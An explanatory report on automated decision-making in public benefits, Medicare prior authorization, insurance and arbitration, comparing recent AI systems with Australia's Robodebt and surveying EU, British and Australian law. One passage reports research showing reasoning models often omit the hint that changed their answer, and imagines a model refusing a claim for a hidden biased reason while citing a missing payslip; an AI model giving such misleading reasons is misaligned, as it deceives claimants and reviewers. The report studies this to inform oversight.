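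The government chose these services because it considers them low-value, so part of the fall in use is probably care that patients did not need. But use also falls when a contractor refuses an injection a patient needs, or when a doctor stops asking because the paperwork takes too long. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Independent doctors would have to review a random sample of refused and abandoned requests to separate useful refusals from harmful ones.

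The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, spotted problems quickly. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. Robodebt had no comparable outside check in its first months, because the department that ran the scheme also judged how well it was working.

The public found out much later, and only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The group published about 1,000 pages in September, and the letters followed in October. According to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the September records describe widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. Such records are good evidence that serious problems occurred, but they cannot show how common wrongful denials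 were.

Members of Congress had to debate the trial without the letters. Democrats asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the trial (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient with records of earlier ones. An older patient with a broken hip, for example, may need several weeks there before going home. In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, alleging that it used the estimates to stop paying for care that patients' doctors said they still needed. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

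Posts on social media have said the tool has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces this claim to the 2023 case. The figure is an overturn rate. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the families allege more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed.

Their complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Taking both figures as true, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The families have a strong argument that UnitedHealth should have looked into the reversals, but these figures are weak evidence that nine in ten denials were wrong.

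How often staff departed from the estimate would be more useful evidence. The complaint alleges that managers expected them to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If that is true, staff had almost no freedom to disagree with the prediction, and it in effect set the length of stay.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool. These could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to employees who missed it. Patients who appealed a single denial had little chance of getting such records.

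### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute hearings, introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system began with construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, such as disputes over unpaid invoices. Both sides must agree to use it.

The software summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct the summary. It then drafts a decision with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits if necessary and signs. Letting the parties see the summary is a useful safeguard, because a builder who notices that the software has missed a payment can say so before the decision. By contrast, many people with a Robodebt learned how the agency had interpreted their income only after it had billed them.

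Errors that get past the human arbitrator are hard to correct. American courts can set aside an arbitration decision only on narrow grounds, which usually exclude ordinary mistakes of fact or law. Most decisions are also confidential, so lawyers cannot easily look for patterns across them.

A Canadian court has set aside an arbitrator's decision for relying too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the decision contained no glaring error, such as a made-up case. The arbitrator's signature is weak evidence of a careful review. A record of what the arbitrator changed in the draft and how long the review took would help show how careful it was.

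### When a language model replaces fixed rules

The AI arbitrator uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read documents and write an answer. Robodebt's software always produced the same false debt from the same pay record, so once someone knew the correct rule, the agency could rerun every case and list the debts that changed.

A language model may give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They drew 500 questions from real court cases, each with facts, arguments from both sides and a choice of who should win. They put each question to the models repeatedly, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers to about 43% of the questions, Gemini 1.5 to about 50% and Claude 3.5 to about 10%.

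These were deliberately hard cases, and companies have since replaced all three models. Newer models may be steadier, and most benefit claims are easier than a disputed appeal, but an agency can't assume that its model will be steady enough. It would need to test the model on the kinds of claims it handles, and test again whenever the supplier updates it.

Inconsistency can even help an agency find mistakes. Suppose a model decides 1,000 claims and has an independent 10% chance of getting each one wrong. The agency runs all the claims a second time:

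| First run | Second run | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 810 |
| Right | Wrong | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | 90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The two runs disagree on 180 claims. Staff who checked only those would find 90 of the 100 original errors. In practice, a model's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misreads a clause the same way every time, both runs will agree and the errors will stay hidden, as they would with a fixed rule.

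Small changes in wording can also affect the decision. One claimant may write "I was let go" and another "my job ended" when the same thing happened to both. An agency can test for this by submitting pairs of claims that differ only in phrasing, grammar or the claimant's name. Fixed rules that use only numbers and ticked boxes avoid this problem, but they also leave out anything a claimant would need to explain in their own words.

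A language model's written reasons may not be the real ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

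An employer might write that a benefit claimant "always exaggerates". The model could refuse the claim because of this remark but give a missing payslip as the reason. The claimant would then spend weeks finding the payslip, and the reviewer would check the payslip and miss the remark. Deleting the remark and running the claim again several times would be a better way to find out why the model refused it than reading the explanation.

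A fault in an AI model is harder to contain when many organisations use the same model. Robodebt's formula harmed people in one country's benefit system, but a few companies supply language models to agencies, insurers and law firms around the world. If a model tends to rate people who write poor English as less credible, the same people could lose a benefit claim, an insurance claim and a dispute with a builder. An appeal would do little to protect them if the reviewer used the same model to summarise the file.

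### The case for automation

Human decision-makers are often inconsistent as well. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2017 that the chance of winning a typical disability benefit appeal could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. Claimants do not choose their judge, so for many of them the result depended partly on luck.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a fictional car accident case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The outcome depended on which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

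This is good evidence that a language model can apply a known legal rule to settled facts more reliably than experts do. But benefit officials often lack the facts. GPT-5 would not have known when a Robodebt recipient's job ended unless somebody obtained the pay records. Some of the judges may also have stretched the law to reach a result they thought fair. That is a fault when the rule is clear, but Australia's job seeker penalties went wrong because officials never used the discretion the law required.

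The Australian MP Kate Chaney, a critic of automated decisions, accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently and free public servants for cases that need judgement, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). Speed alone helps someone who is waiting for money to pay the rent.

The old aged care system also had serious faults, wrongly allocating more than A$4 billion, according to AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt*. A tool that makes some mistakes could still be better, but the department would have to measure both systems against the same standard to know. The tool can do little to shorten the queue for assessments, because a person still carries them out. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

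### What European and British law would have caught

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The right does not apply if the person consents, if a contract makes the decision necessary, or if a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

If this rule had applied in Australia, it would have covered the early Robodebts that software raised without staff involvement. The government might have relied on an existing Australian law that let computers make social security decisions, but it would still have had to show adequate safeguards. That would have been hard because its letter left out the phone number. A data protection authority could also have ordered changes for everyone without waiting for a test case.

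The Dutch experience is a reason for caution, because the tax authority kept taking back whole years of childcare benefit until October 2019, even though the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Article 22 seemed not to apply because officials made the final decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court took a broader view, holding in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover a risk score that officials nearly always follow.

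The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for AI that public bodies use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. Suppliers must test accuracy, check the training data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights beforehand and tell those affected that they are using AI. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

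The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt at all, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and Robodebt's software divided a year's pay by 26. The Dutch risk model learned from past applications, so the Act would cover it, and a check for bias should have led to questions about its use of nationality. The check would not have changed the all-or-nothing repayment rule, because that rule was part of how the authority read the benefit law.

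Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, with stricter conditions if they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a person review it.

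Most of these protections work only if the affected person acts. Most people in Robodebt's 2015 trial did not answer the first letter, so a right to ask for human review would have done little for them. It might not have helped the others much either if the reviewing official also averaged their income. The British law's requirement that human involvement be "meaningful" is more useful. The Michigan employee who only typed in a claimant's handwritten answers would presumably not meet that requirement.

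### What Australia requires and what it plans

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must list in their privacy policies the types of automated decisions they make that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. They must also list the kinds of personal information their programs use to make these decisions, according to Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

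The welfare agency could have met this duty by writing that it used tax records to decide whether people owed money, without mentioning averaging. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing already publishes something similar about aged care. Its *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) names the algorithm that classifies people for home support, but a year later the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how the answers produced the result.

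Disclosure would at least show where agencies use automation. At least 23 federal agencies make automated decisions, but only four clearly said so on their websites, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). If agencies disclosed this, a lawyer who saw three clients with the same odd result would know to ask about the software.

A bill that Kate Chaney MP introduced on 7 September 2026 goes much further. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes one standard for the whole federal government, with human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. The bill concerns automated decisions in general, so it would include systems that follow fixed rules, which the EU's AI Act leaves out.

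It is meant to carry out the two royal commission recommendations that the aged care department did not follow. Publishing the business rules would probably have done the most to stop Robodebt, because outsiders could have seen the flaw in averaging. An override would have helped only if officials had time to open the files and knew that averaging was unreliable.

The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own framework. It consulted the public in 2024 and early 2025 and listed the framework among its AI safety priorities in July 2026. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said the department was still consulting so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". That is a fair aim for a law covering so many kinds of decision, but agencies have kept automating in the meantime.

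The largest expansion may come in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. A government bill debated in 2026 would let software decide who gets support and how much. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, and his colleague Sarah Sacher criticised the bill in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS (2026)). They are concerned that it allows software to make decisions involving discretion, where there may be no single right answer, though they don't object to automating simple calculations.

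The bill would also remove the usual internal review for automated decisions and let the head of the scheme's agency intervene at their discretion. Internal review did little to stop Robodebt, but it gave each person someone to ask. An agency head cannot read thousands of files, so most people would depend on someone telling the head about their case.

The NDIS bill requires guidance on automated decisions but leaves its content to the government. As with Robodebt, the government also faces financial pressure, since its May budget included A$37.8 billion in expected savings over four years from the wider changes. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported on 17 August that the bill was expected to pass that week with opposition support.
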